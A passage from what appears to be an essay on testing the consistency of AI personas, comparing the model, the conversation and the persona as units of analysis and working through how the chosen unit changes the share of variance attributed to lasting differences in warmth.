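| Observation | Model as the unit | Conversation as the unit | Persona across conversations as the unit |
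|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor turns hostile halfway through a conversation | Inconsistency | Inconsistency | One persona replaces another |
| Two conversations running at once contradict each other | Inconsistency | A difference between two units | Inconsistency, if both show the same persona |
| The same hostile character returns in a new conversation | More variation within the model | A new unit that resembles an old one | Consistency |

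Beckmann and Butlin argue that contradictory beliefs in two conversations are not a serious problem if the conversations contained different information. A person's beliefs also change with experience, though at different times rather than in parallel. Testers therefore need to include the same information in both conversations before counting a contradiction as inconsistency.

The main objection to treating a persona as one individual across conversations is that no memory connects those conversations. An agent's stored notes partly connect its own conversations, but they don't connect them to another agent's. Ana's and Ben's assistants may show the same persona even though neither has a record of the other's conversations.

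The choice of unit also changes the share of variance attributed to lasting differences. Suppose the variance in warmth is 0.04 between models, 0.06 between agents on the same model, 0.05 between one agent's conversations and 0.05 between repeated runs, for a total of 0.20. The share is 20 per cent if the unit is the model, 50 per cent if it is the agent and 75 per cent if it is the conversation. The first figure matters to a company choosing a model, and the second to Ana, who wants to know whether her assistant will treat her the same way next month.

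A persona is the hardest unit to test fairly. If the tester counts a new persona whenever the behaviour changes, every persona will be consistent by definition. The tester therefore has to draw the boundaries using something other than the behaviour being scored, such as the model's activations. That works only if personas occupy separate regions inside the model. The evidence for this is partial so far, strongest for the ordinary assistant and weaker for the malicious persona and for one that claims to be conscious. If personas blend gradually into one another, any boundary between them will be arbitrary.
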